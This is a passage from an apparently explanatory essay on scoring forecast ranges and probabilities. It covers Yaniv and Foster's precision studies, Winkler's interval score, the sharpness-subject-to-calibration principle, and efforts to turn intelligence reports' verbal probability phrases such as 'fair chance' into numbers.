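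This wasn't necessarily foolish. If we take the midpoint of each range as the speaker's best guess, the narrow range was slightly closer to the truth (145, off by 14) than the wide one (175, off by 16), as well as far more definite.

Yaniv and Foster's model measures a range's error relative to the precision it claims. If $t$ is the truth, $m$ the midpoint and $g$ the width, the size of the relative error is

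$$\frac{|t-m|}{g}.$$

The midpoints of the ranges 120–140 and 130–132 are about equally far from 159, the correct number of UN members. But their relative errors, which divide that distance by the width of the range, are about 1.5 and 14. The speaker who said 130–132 claimed to know the answer almost exactly, so a similar miss looks much worse.

The model adds this error to a penalty that grows with the width. Widening a range reduces its relative error but increases the penalty, and the best range balances the two. For the UN question, the relative errors are 1.4 for 140–150 and 0.06 for 50–300. Suppose, for illustration, that the penalty is a constant times the natural logarithm of the width. The wide range is 25 times as wide, so its penalty is larger by 3.2 times the constant. The narrow range then has the lower total if the constant is larger than about 0.42, so listeners who care only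 moderately about precision would prefer it even if they know it is wrong.

### Why people's ranges are too narrow

If listeners like narrow ranges, speakers have a reason to give them. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, asked three groups the same 42 general-knowledge questions on subjects such as history, geography, science and sport, including the height of Mount Everest and the date of the first transatlantic flight.

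One group of 44 University of Chicago students answered as if a friend had asked them in casual conversation. Each question came with four to six scales, divided into progressively finer units such as centuries, decades and years, and the students marked one interval on the scale of their choice. The coarsest scale was a single interval containing every possible answer, for students who knew nothing about the subject. Another 43 people gave ranges they were 95% confident contained the truth, and 44 more gave a best guess and a plus-or-minus error.

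| Instructions | Ranges containing the truth | Typical width | Widening needed for 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual answer on a chosen scale | 55% | 11.4 | 9 times |
| 95% range | 43% | 13.2 | 17 times |
| Best guess, plus or minus | 45% | 12.9 | 15 times |

People who were supposed to give ranges that contained the right answer 95% of the time succeeded less than half the time. Their ranges were not significantly wider than those of people imagining a chat with a friend. To reach 95%, even the best calibrated of them would have needed to make every range five times as wide. For someone who puts the US population at 200 to 260 million, that means 80 to 380 million. Typically, the ranges needed to be 17 times as wide, which in this example means from below zero to 740 million. Students who saw this in class objected that such ranges would be worthless. Some also noticed that they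 could do well on the task by answering "zero to one billion" to 95% of the questions.

The casual answers were still informative, however. On every scale except the one that covered everything, between 37% and 56% of the answers were right. If the students had used the finest scale for every question, they would have been right only 5% of the time, so they must have chosen finer units when they knew more. In all three groups, wider ranges went with larger errors. Yaniv and Foster therefore suggest reading a range as a sign of how far off the speaker is likely to be. Someone who names a decade may well be wrong by a decade or two but is very unlikely to be wrong by a century.

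Yaniv and Foster explain the narrow ranges partly by when speakers are rewarded. Listeners can tell immediately whether a forecast is informative, but they may have to wait a long time to learn whether it is accurate. If a forecaster says that inflation will be between 2% and 20%, listeners are disappointed at once, and they may have stopped paying attention by the time the forecast proves correct next year. This explanation is plausible, but the 1997 studies don't test it directly, because nobody was waiting to use the answers. It assumes people bring their conversational habits to a questionnaire.

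Other experiments suggest that they do. *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, a post co-written by Matthew Mandelkern, describes a study in which people gave ten 90% ranges and then estimated how many were right. On average they said six, so they apparently had much less than 90% confidence in their ranges. In another study, people's 80% ranges contained the truth only 39% of the time. When the researchers asked separately for a number that was probably too low and a number that was probably too high, the ranges contained it 57% of the time.

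*The case for overconfidence is overstated* argues that asking for a range encourages people to rule out as many answers as they can. When the question asks only for a lower limit, it argues, 50 million is no less informative than 60 million. Still, 57% is well short of 80%, so the wording of the question can't be the whole explanation.

People who know little find it hardest to resist the pressure to be informative, since they may have no answer that is both precise and likely to be true. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that such people often gave answers more precise than their confidence justified, even when they could be as vague as they liked. Allowing them to say "don't know" let them avoid giving such answers.

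You can also correct your own ranges. A blog post, *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), recommends widening an intuitive 50% range by half on a logarithmic scale. The author guessed that the American football player Tom Brady had thrown for 20,000 to 100,000 yards in his career, and widened this to 13,000 to 150,000. The actual figure was 89,214, which was within the original range. One example can't show whether the correction is the right size, but it is much smaller than multiplying by 17, partly because a 50% range is supposed to miss half the time.

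### The interval score

To reward honest ranges, a score has to penalise both width and misses, in the right proportion. The interval score, which Robert Winkler proposed in 1972, does this for a range from $l$ to $u$ at confidence level $1-a$:

$$\text{interval score} = (u-l) + \frac{2}{a}\times(\text{distance by which the truth falls outside}).$$

Lower is better. For a 90% range, $a$ is 0.1, so each unit by which the range misses costs 20 points. Suppose the truth turns out to be 130:

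| 90% range | Width | Misses by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 140 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 80 to 120 | 40 | 10 | 240 |
| 0 to 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 70 to 75 | 5 | 55 | 1,105 |

The range 0 to 1,000 contains the true answer but scores far worse than the near miss. It still beats 70 to 75, which is too narrow for the size of its error. An unlimited range has an infinitely bad score, so giving nine unlimited ranges no longer works.

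The score rewards honesty because the best range to report is the one that matches your beliefs. Raising the upper end of a 90% range by one small unit always adds one penalty point, but it removes 20 if the truth lies above the range. Raising it therefore improves your expected score as long as you think the truth has more than a 1 in 20 chance of lying above the range. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so the best range leaves a 5% chance on each side. At other confidence levels, the factor $2/a$ adjusts the penalty for a miss to match.

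If we treat the answers to the UN question as 90% ranges, the interval score favors the narrow range, as the participants did. The range 140–150 misses by 9 and scores 10 + 20 × 9 = 190, while 50–300 scores 250 (lower is better). But if the speakers had claimed 95% confidence, each unit of error would have added 40 points, and the narrow range would have scored worse, with 370 against 250. So whether the participants were right to prefer it depends on how much confidence the speakers meant to express, which we can't tell from the ranges alone.

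Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, consider ranges that leave an equal chance of the answer falling above or below them. They show that the interval score is essentially the only proper score for such ranges that treats misses above and below alike and doesn't change when every number shifts by the same amount. But the score is in the same units as the quantity being forecast, so an average over several questions means little if one answer is a latitude and another is a population.

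They also explain why the original quiz is so hard to score. Respondents can give any range with a 90% chance of containing the truth, and there are usually infinitely many. Earlier researchers had proved that no score is strictly proper for this request. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that asking for the shortest such range doesn't solve the problem for many realistic kinds of uncertainty.

One of their examples shows the difficulty. Suppose you believe that a quantity has a 90% chance of lying between 0 and 1 and a 10% chance of lying between 2 and 5. Your shortest 90% range is 0 to 1. Now suppose you spread a tiny part of that 90% between 1 and 2. The range 0 to 1 now falls just short of 90%, so your shortest 90% range becomes 0 to 2. But your expected score for each range changes only slightly. If 0 to 1 had the better expected score before, it still does, so you expect to score better by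 reporting 0 to 1 even though it is no longer your 90% range.

Organisers who want honest 90% ranges should therefore ask for two numbers, one with a 5% chance of being too high and one with a 5% chance of being too low, and grade them with the interval score. Forecasting competitions and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a collection of epidemic forecasts, have used versions of this score. Organisers can also fix the width of the range and let forecasters choose only where to put it. Forecasters then can't gain by widening their ranges, and counting hits is a proper score.

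Even the interval score can fail to penalise a range that covers every possible answer when the answer is a whole number. Brehmer and Gneiting consider a count that is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. If a forecaster is asked for an 80% range, 1 to 2 has a width of 1 and an expected penalty of 2 for misses, while 0 to 3 has a width of 3 and can't miss. Both have an expected score of 3, so the forecaster loses nothing by covering every possible outcome.

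### Sharpness subject to calibration

The aim is to make ranges as narrow as possible while keeping their coverage right. In 2007 Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery extended this to forecasts that give probabilities to all possible values. Their general principle is to maximise sharpness subject to calibration. *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (Syrjänen, 2025) still describes this as a central objective of probabilistic forecasting.

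The principle needs care, because a forecaster can narrow the wrong ranges. In a simulation by Gneiting and Raftery, three methods each produced 100,000 ranges at the 95% level for a series that was much harder to predict at some times than at others.

| Method | Coverage | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True 2.5% and 97.5% points each time | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| The same range every time | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
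| Smallest average width with 95% coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The method with the narrowest ranges has the right coverage, but it achieves this by shrinking its range to a single point when the uncertainty is greatest. It misses the hardest cases by design, much as someone might deliberately give an impossible range for one quiz question. Its interval score is worse than that of the method that uses the true probabilities.

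The usual calibration check for forecasts of a whole distribution looks at where each outcome fell within the forecast. Over many forecasts, a tenth of the outcomes should fall in the lowest tenth of the forecast distribution, half below its median, and so on. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery hoped that the sharpest forecaster who passes a suitable calibration check would be the one who knows the true distributions. They also made a weaker conjecture, that a sufficiently calibrated forecaster is on average no sharper than someone who knows the truth. They proved the weaker conjecture for forecasters who issue the same distribution every time, measuring sharpness by variance.

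*On a Conjectured Sharpness Principle for Probabilistic Forecasting with Calibration* (Pal, 2009) offered a proof of the weaker conjecture for the usual calibration check. But the result was false, and Pal gave a counterexample the following year. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (Machete, 2012) reproduces the counterexample.

For example, a forecaster predicts waiting times with an exponential distribution, a standard model for them, using an average of one hour in odd weeks and half an hour in even weeks. The true wait behaves like the longer of two random draws from the forecast in odd weeks and the shorter of two in even weeks, so the forecasts are too low in odd weeks and too high in even ones. The chance that the outcome falls in the lowest share $p$ of the forecast is $p^2$ in odd weeks and $2p-p^2$ in even weeks. These average exactly $p$, so the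 errors cancel and the forecaster passes. Yet the average variance is 0.625 for the forecasts and 0.656 for the true distributions, so this mistaken forecaster is sharper than one who knows the true distributions.

The weaker conjecture does hold under a stricter check, which groups together all the occasions with the same forecast and requires the outcomes in each group to be distributed as the forecast said. The variance of the outcomes in a group equals the average of their true variances plus the variance of their true means. It can't be smaller than the average true variance, so forecasts that pass the check can't be sharper than the truth. The waiting-time forecaster fails it, because only a quarter of the waits in odd weeks fall below the forecast median.

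A forecaster can also pass a weak calibration check with confident forecasts that are usually wrong. In another example in Machete's paper, the true value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each time, the forecaster picks one slice of that range at random, say a tenth of it, and says the value will certainly fall there. Nine in ten of these forecasts are wrong, but they average out to the true distribution, so they pass a check that compares only the averages.

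Professional forecasts can also be too wide. Machete examined the Bank of England's inflation forecasts from 1993 to 2005, 44 for each horizon. At horizons of a year or more, every forecast was less sharp than a constant forecast based on how inflation had varied over roughly the same period. The constant forecast had the benefit of hindsight, since nobody in 1993 could have known how stable inflation would be.

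Syrjänen proposes measuring sharpness on a scale from 0 to 1. A forecast that rules out two of four possible outcomes and treats the other two as equally likely scores two thirds. One that rules out nothing and favours nothing, such as 50% on a yes-or-no question, scores 0. Syrjänen recommends using the measure alongside calibration checks.

### A chance of rain "between 0 and 1"

Forecasters can also give ranges of probabilities, as weather services do when they announce a 10–20% chance of rain. The widest possible range, "between 0 and 1", is always right. Even a long record of outcomes can't show it to be wrong, though such a record could show that forecasts of 50% were.

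Nevertheless, "somewhere between 0 and 1" may be the honest answer. Suppose someone will draw a ball from an urn of black and white balls in unknown proportions. If you give black a 50% chance, your forecast is the same as for a fair coin landing heads, even though you know much more about the coin. Saying 50% about many such urns also implies that about half of the balls drawn will be black, for which you may have no evidence. If you say "somewhere between 0 and 1", you admit that you don't know. A critic can reply that you should still choose a number if a decision depends on it, but needing a number doesn't give you evidence for it.

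Scoring is easier if the forecaster has an exact probability in mind but publishes a range. Mitchell and Ferro study this case in *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts*, for forecasters who must choose from a fixed list of ranges that don't overlap. A simple method is to apply the Brier score to the midpoint of the chosen range, but this is proper only if all the ranges are equally wide. Suppose the list includes 12.5–25% and 25–50%, with midpoints of 18.75% and 37.5%. A forecaster who believes 27% should choose the higher range, but would get a better expected score by choosing the lower one, because its midpoint is closer to 27%.

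Mitchell and Ferro derive a correction that subtracts the square of half the range's width (along with a constant that is the same for every range). For a forecaster who believes $q$ and chooses the range from $a$ to $b$, the expected score is then

$$q(1-q) + (q-a)(q-b),$$

leaving out the constant. The second term is negative when $q$ lies inside the range and positive when it lies outside, so choosing the right range always pays.

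The correction works only because the list is fixed. If forecasters could choose any range, the two terms would cancel for "between 0 and 1", and that forecast would score 0 whatever happened. It gives no information, yet 0 is a perfect Brier score and better than an honest forecaster who says exactly 50% can expect.

Suppose an organiser tries to set a fairer penalty for "between 0 and 1" by making it a fixed number, while exact probabilities get the Brier score. If the penalty is 0.26, the answer is always worse than saying 50%, which scores 0.25 whatever happens. A penalty of 0.24 is too low, because anyone who believes a probability between 40% and 60% expects a penalty of more than 0.24 for saying so and would do better to claim ignorance. At exactly 0.25, the answer is equivalent to saying 50%.

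Giving "between 0 and 1" a penalty of $x$ if it rains and a different penalty $y$ if it doesn't won't help. An exact forecast of $q$ has a penalty of $(1-q)^2$ if it rains and $q^2$ if it doesn't. If $\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{y}$ is at least 1, some exact forecast does at least as well as "between 0 and 1" in either case, so an ignorant forecaster has no reason to prefer the honest answer. If the sum is less than 1, some exact forecast does worse in both cases, and a forecaster who believes that probability gains by claiming not to know. No choice of $x$ and $y$ makes honesty strictly better for both forecasters. The log score has the same problem. The reply under *the case for overconfidence is overstated* mentions it as a known difficulty with imprecise probabilities and suggests it may also affect ranges of quantities. The interval score solves it for those ranges by requiring two definite numbers.

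One way around the difficulty is to ask the forecaster for a single probability, which a proper rule can score, and separately for how much evidence it rests on, which doesn't affect the score. Forecasters then gain nothing by pleading ignorance, but can still distinguish the urn from the coin. Another way is to treat "between 0 and 1" as "don't know" and publish how often each forecaster says it.

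Listeners can also judge a range of probabilities by whether it settles what they should do. Suppose you carry an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 30%. You would leave it at home if the forecast were "10–20%" and take it if the forecast were "40–70%", though neither range gives an exact chance. A forecast of "20–40%" would leave you undecided, but someone who takes an umbrella only above 50% would leave it at home. Anyone whose choice depends on the forecast would still be undecided after hearing "between 0 and 1".

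## "Fair chance" in intelligence reports: turning vague words into numbers

In March 1951 a US National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgement of the country's intelligence agencies, warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had overseen the text, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This shocked the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls then asking the other board members what odds they had in mind when they agreed to the wording. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

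No attack came, so a forecast of 20% would have had a Brier score of 0.04, Kent's 65% would have had 0.42, and 80% would have had 0.64. If the attack had come, the 80% forecast would have scored best. The published phrase fits all these numbers, so no outcome could have counted against it. If the board had published "20–80%", readers would at least have known how little its members agreed.

Ten years later, President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to evaluate a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports that the chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30% but wrote that the plan had "a fair chance". The report's author expected people to take this as "not too good". Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable and approved the invasion, which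 failed.

### Kent's chart and its successors

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the meaning of such phrases with a chart:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

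They kept "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned phrases such as "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility". Used this way, "possible" means only that the probability is somewhere between 0 and 1. Planners learn from it that they may need to prepare for something, but not how likely it is. Kent warned that readers would stop paying attention if analysts also used the word for trivial matters.

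The chart has gaps, such as the one around 15%, and some of its phrases can mislead even when writers use them correctly. Kent admits that calling a 30% chance of something dangerous "improbable" will probably reassure readers more than the writer intended. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought he was giving language a bogus precision. They added that many readers were poets too and would miss the exact meaning however carefully he wrote. Kent conceded this but deplored it. He eventually gave up on printing the chart in every estimate. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey that accompanied Kent's essay, found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other expressions.

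Official scales now use numbers to define words of probability, as Kent wanted. The one that the US Director of National Intelligence issued in 2015 has seven steps, including "remote" (1–5%), "even chance" (45–55%) and "almost certain" (95–99%). But analysts don't always use the words it defines, so the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner were too optimistic when they wrote that December, in the Wall Street Journal's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* (2015), that the intelligence community had finally replaced vague words with precise numbers. As Friedman and colleagues point out, the 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US presidential election includes such a scale, but its key judgements use "high confidence" and "moderate confidence" instead of any of the terms on it. Kesselman (2008), in *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence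 estimates*, found that the most common expression in the key judgements of these estimates since the 1950s was "will".

### Asking readers for the number

Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, turned the question that the State Department had put to Kent into a method for scoring published reports:

1. List every event that the document forecasts unconditionally, keeping close to the original wording.
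2. Give the document and the list to several readers. Each writes down the probability that the text conveys for each event, whatever they personally believe. Average their answers.
3. Give the list of events to other raters, who haven't seen the document or the probabilities and don't know whether it predicted that each event would happen. They research what happened and can answer "I don't know".
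4. Score the average probabilities against the raters' verdicts.

For example, a 2007 estimate on Iraq judged that outside actors were "not likely to be a major driver of violence". The listed event was that they would not be one between January 2007 and July 2009. Two readers took the text to mean 80% and 85%, averaging about 0.83, and a third declined to answer. One rater then judged that outside actors had been a major driver, which meant the event had not happened. Another rater couldn't say. A single verdict counted if nobody contradicted it, so the forecast had an error of 0.83.

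The same sentence said that outsiders were unlikely to be a major driver of stability either. The readers gave this the same probabilities, but the one verdict was that the forecast had come true, so its error was only 0.17. Both scores depend on what one person understood by "major driver". An earlier paper, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman's *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (2010), gives this phrase as an example of wording that left raters unable to answer.

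Lehner and colleagues applied the method to 14 documents. Nine came from Stratfor, a private intelligence company, and three from Jane's, a publisher best known for covering military equipment. The other two were the declassified key judgements of National Intelligence Estimates. The documents contained forecasts about 237 events, and for all but one, most readers were willing to name a probability. The readers agreed fairly well, though one reader's probabilities averaged 71% and another's 62%. The raters were able to determine the outcomes of 187 events, of which 115 had happened and 72 had not.

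### A poor error score and good calibration

The forecasts looked bad on one measure but were well calibrated. The average inferred probability was 0.744 for events that happened and 0.517 for events that did not, so even the events that didn't happen sounded slightly more likely than not. The mean absolute error, the average unsquared gap between the probability and the outcome, was 0.356, compared with 0.5 for always saying 50%. On calibration, the share of events that happened differed from the inferred probability by only 11 percentage points on average.

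Lehner and colleagues conclude that calibration is informative here but error scores are not, because report authors choose which forecasts to print. In short reports on difficult subjects, they leave out the obvious and prefer to describe what probably will happen, so 114 of the 187 inferred probabilities were between 0.7 and 0.9. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster considers 100 events but reveals only the ten forecasts closest to 75%. The expected absolute error of those ten is about 0.37 however well the forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones, so they are almost no use for judging that skill.

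This is a good reason not to compare the reports' error scores with scores from other sets of questions. It also explains why the selection can leave calibration unchanged. If authors choose forecasts only by their probability, about three quarters of the printed 75% forecasts will still come true. But authors may also word their shakiest forecasts so loosely that nobody can tell whether they came true, and then the forecasts that remain will look better than the whole set.

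Good calibration also can't show that the analysts knew anything, since they could have achieved it by giving all 187 events a probability of 61%. Better evidence is that events happened more often when the reports used stronger language. In the 2010 paper, which covers ten of the same documents, 7 of the 15 events that readers judged about 60% likely happened, as did 28 of the 34 they judged about 80% likely. Lehner and colleagues consider the measures that reward this kind of sorting largely uninformative for these documents.

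The absolute error has another problem, which is that it isn't a proper scoring rule. (Lehner and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't claim it is, and chose it because it is easy to understand.) It rewards exaggeration, as a comparison with three constant forecasts on the same 187 events shows:

| Forecast | Mean absolute error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The reports, as readers understood them | 0.356 | just under 0.20 |
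| 100% for every event | 0.385 | 0.385 |
| 61% for every event (the base rate) | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| 50% for every event | 0.50 | 0.25 |

On absolute error, a forecaster who says everything is certain to happen does almost as well as the reports and much better than one who always gives the base rate, but that forecaster ranks last on the Brier score. The published figures don't include a Brier score for the reports, but their calibration and discrimination statistics imply the value in the table. That value is roughly a fifth better than the base rate's score, so Lehner and colleagues are too harsh when they say the error score suggests "very poor accuracy".

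### The forecasts that nobody could settle

The scores leave out 50 of the 237 events, about a fifth, and these may be the vaguest. One comes from the Iraq estimate, which said that Turkey was determined to eliminate a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq. Readers took this to mean a 70%, 50% or 30% chance that Turkey would do so. The two raters then disagreed about whether it had happened, so the event was excluded and its vagueness did not count against the estimate.

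The missing events could change the calibration result considerably. The settled events had an average inferred probability of 66%, and 61% of them happened. If the other 50 also averaged 66%, anywhere from 49% to 70% of all 237 events could have happened. We can't assume that all 50 were empty forecasts, because some of the events may have been clear enough but hard to research.

Raters also made mistakes on the events they judged. When two raters both reached a judgment, they agreed 79% of the time. If they were equally accurate and erred independently, each must have been right about 88% of the time, because 0.88² + 0.12² is about 0.79. Lehner and colleagues used this to correct the observed frequencies. For example, 41 of the 51 events (80%) with an inferred probability of about 90% were counted as having happened, and the correction raised this to 84%. The overall results hardly changed.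 But raters who share a misunderstanding of "major driver" don't err independently, and the correction doesn't account for that.

### Readers who already know the outcome

For 11 of the documents, the readers inferred probabilities years after the events. Someone who remembers that an event happened may read "fair chance" as a higher probability than the wording supports. To check for this, Lehner and colleagues had the readers assess three Stratfor forecasts for 2011 early that year.

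| Documents | Events | Average probability if it happened, minus average if it didn't | Mean absolute error | Average calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All read afterwards | 135 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Stratfor, read afterwards | 59 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Stratfor, read beforehand | 52 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

If hindsight had helped the readers, the first two rows would have looked better than the third. They look slightly worse, which is reassuring, but the readers assessed different forecasts for each row, and those for 2011 may have been easier. The Sudan forecast for that year included 14 events that didn't happen, and readers had given them an average probability of 7.5%. A cleaner test would be to give the same old report to people who know what happened and people who don't. Lehner and colleagues recommend including some uninformed readers in future studies.

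### Classified reports and a prediction market

Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, used the method on 41 reports by US intelligence analysts and compared the reports' accuracy with that of an internal prediction market. They took 99 questions from the reports, keeping 28 close to the original wording and making the other 71 precise. For instance, a passage about "widespread fighting" might become a question about whether fighting would cause at least 100 deaths within a week.

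This time the calibration was poor. Readers put 22 of the events at around 50%, and only 2 of those happened. The mean absolute error was 0.416 for the reports and 0.302 for the market. But only about 18 of the 99 events happened, so someone who gave every event a 0% chance would have had an error of about 0.18, lower than both.

The reports did about equally badly on the vaguer questions and the precise ones, with errors of 0.427 and 0.412. This is evidence against the explanation that the precise questions described something narrower and less likely than the reports had meant. Stastny and Lehner have no obvious explanation for the errors, though the questions seemed particularly hard to them.

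The readers also disagreed much more. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, their answers differed by at least 50 percentage points. Lehner and colleagues had suggested in 2010 that a gap this wide is evidence that a forecast was largely meaningless. Measuring this disagreement may be the most useful part of the method, because it can identify an empty forecast before anyone knows the outcome.

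Averaging the readings hides the disagreement. Suppose one reader takes a phrase to mean 20% and another takes it to mean 80%. Scored separately, they have an average Brier score of (0.04 + 0.64)/2 = 0.34 whatever happens. Scored on their average of 50%, they get 0.25, so a phrase that readers can't agree on gets the same score as an honest "50%". In general, if $r$ is each reader's probability, $\bar r$ is their average and $y$ is the outcome,

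$$\text{average of }(r-y)^2 = (\bar r-y)^2 + \text{average of }(r-\bar r)^2 .$$

The last term is the penalty for vagueness, and scoring the average leaves it out. Stastny and Lehner tried both approaches, and their comparison with the market came out much the same.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell...*, doubted that the readers' interpretations measured the reports at all. Each reader had given a personal forecast just before reading the report, and these forecasts correlated at 0.52 with what the readers then said the reports meant. The personal forecasts were also better, with an average Brier score of 0.194, close to the market's 0.188, against 0.252 for the interpretations. Mandel suspected that the readers had largely given their own beliefs instead of doing the hard task of extracting a number from a long text.

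Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, replied that forecasts of the same events will be correlated even if neither influences the other. If you guess next year's monthly temperatures in Toronto and then copy a website's forecast, both will show July warmer than January, even though your guesses didn't affect what you copied. They therefore compared each reader's interpretations with other readers' beliefs and found a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.43 for the reader's own beliefs. The difference suggests that personal beliefs account for roughly 12% of the variation in the interpretations, a real bias but a much smaller one than Mandel feared.

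They also questioned whether there was any true number to recover. They argued that an author who writes "fair chance" may mean nothing more precise than that, so the method measures reports as readers understand them. That is reasonable, since readers act on the reports, but it means that a bad score may be the fault of the author, the reader or the wording.

### When analysts write the number themselves

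Analysts covering the Middle East and Africa in a Canadian government unit avoided the guesswork by putting numbers next to their forecasts, such as "very unlikely [1/10]". They did this in internal drafts from 2005 to 2011 and left the numbers out of the finished reports. Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 of these forecasts in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.074 and removed 76% of the uncertainty, compared with about 28% for the reports in Lehner and colleagues' study.

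The analysts were too cautious, if anything. Reading each 75% as 90%, each 90% as 100%, and moving low probabilities toward 0% in the same way would have cut the average calibration gap from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. But they rarely gave probabilities between 40% and 60%, and they might have done so more often if they had only wanted to play it safe.

Even here, many forecasts were too vague to score. About 16% of the unconditional forecasts had no number, because they used words like "could" and "might" that were too imprecise to translate. Of those with numbers, about 20% had no clear outcome. Mandel and Barnes added each group back, treating "could" and "might" as 50% and unclear outcomes as partly true or unknown. The Brier score rose to 0.097 with the first group and 0.090 with the second. These scores are reassuring about the analysts' skill, but counting "could" as 50% assigns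 analysts a probability they had avoided stating. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2018), a later study by Mandel and Barnes, also found good calibration, but only 2,013 of its 3,622 forecasts could be coded.

Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, suspected that the Canadian questions were easy, because more than half of the forecasts had a Brier score of 0 or 0.01. They noted that it is easier to score well forecasting the weather in Phoenix than in St. Louis, and that nobody has a reliable way to rate the difficulty of political questions beforehand. The Canadian questions could still have been easy even though close to half of the events happened.

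### How much do coarse words cost?

Friedman and colleagues estimated what forecasters lose by using words instead of numbers, even if everyone understands the words perfectly. They took 888,328 numerical forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament and rounded each one to the middle of the band it would fall in on a verbal scale. They used a scale with three bands to represent low, moderate and high confidence, and one with two bands to represent phrases like "we judge", which imply only that something is probably true.

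| Scale | Average rise in Brier score, all forecasters | Average rise, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Official seven-step scale of 2015 | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Three confidence levels | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two bands | 31.4% | 562% |

The best forecasters lose the most because they often have good reason to give probabilities near 0 or 1. Someone who correctly believes that an event has a 2% chance expects a Brier score of about 0.02. With three bands, that forecast becomes 17%, and the expected score doubles to about 0.04.

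Most forecasters lose almost no accuracy by using the official scale, so well-defined words can be nearly as good as numbers. But the study assumes that readers know where each band begins and ends. It doesn't account for misunderstandings, such as when one person writes "fair chance" to mean 30% and another reads it as good odds.

### The analysts' case for words

Analysts have told Lehner and Stastny that readers tend to mistake a number for the result of a formal statistical analysis, so numbers would cause even more misunderstanding than words. The US National Intelligence Council gave a similar reason in 2007, writing that precise ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". The intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance, apart from the analyst's gut feeling. The rounding study suggests that such small distinctions carry some information,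 though not much for the average forecaster.

Experiments partly support the worry about numbers. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser) found that national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information, the opposite of what critics of numbers predict. But when participants estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made overconfidence worse, especially among the weaker forecasters. Training may help. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a later study of national security officials, reports that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

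Numbers can be vague too, and one near 50% may mean little more than "we don't know". Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the CIA's deputy director put the chance that bin Laden was in the compound at 60%, while other analysts said 40%. KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014) quotes President Obama later calling it "a 55-45 situation" and explaining that they could not say definitively that bin Laden was there.

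Report writers also defend vague descriptions of events. Stratfor forecast in 2006 that the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme would probably end with Tehran "backing down". Writers of such reports told Lehner and colleagues that phrases like this express something a precise definition would lose, in this case that Iran would accept less than it wanted. They have a point, but after a negotiated settlement both sides could claim that the other had backed down, and replacing "probably" with "70%" wouldn't settle which side was right. A writer could keep the phrase and add one or two specific events that would count as backing down, though this would make the report longer.

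Analysts also object to scoring itself. They told Lehner, Michelson and Adelman that a warning may be most useful when they are still unsure of it, and that a good warning can prevent the event it predicts. On the first objection, an unsure analyst can still warn early of a 10% chance and be scored fairly over many such warnings. The second is more serious. If a government reads "70%" and prevents the event, the analyst gets a bad score for a useful forecast. Rewording the forecast to say what will happen if the government does nothing doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can settle that question once the government acts.

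Without scores, however, analysts have to judge their own records from memory. Political experts in Tetlock's research remembered their probabilities as 10 to 15 percentage points closer to the outcome than they had been. An expert who wrote down 60% can check that number later, but one who wrote that something "may occur" can sincerely remember having meant "probably" if it happened and "probably not" if it didn't. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organisations still don't systematically track how accurate their forecasts are.

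## Pundits who hedge: the Hamilton College study and the 40% rule

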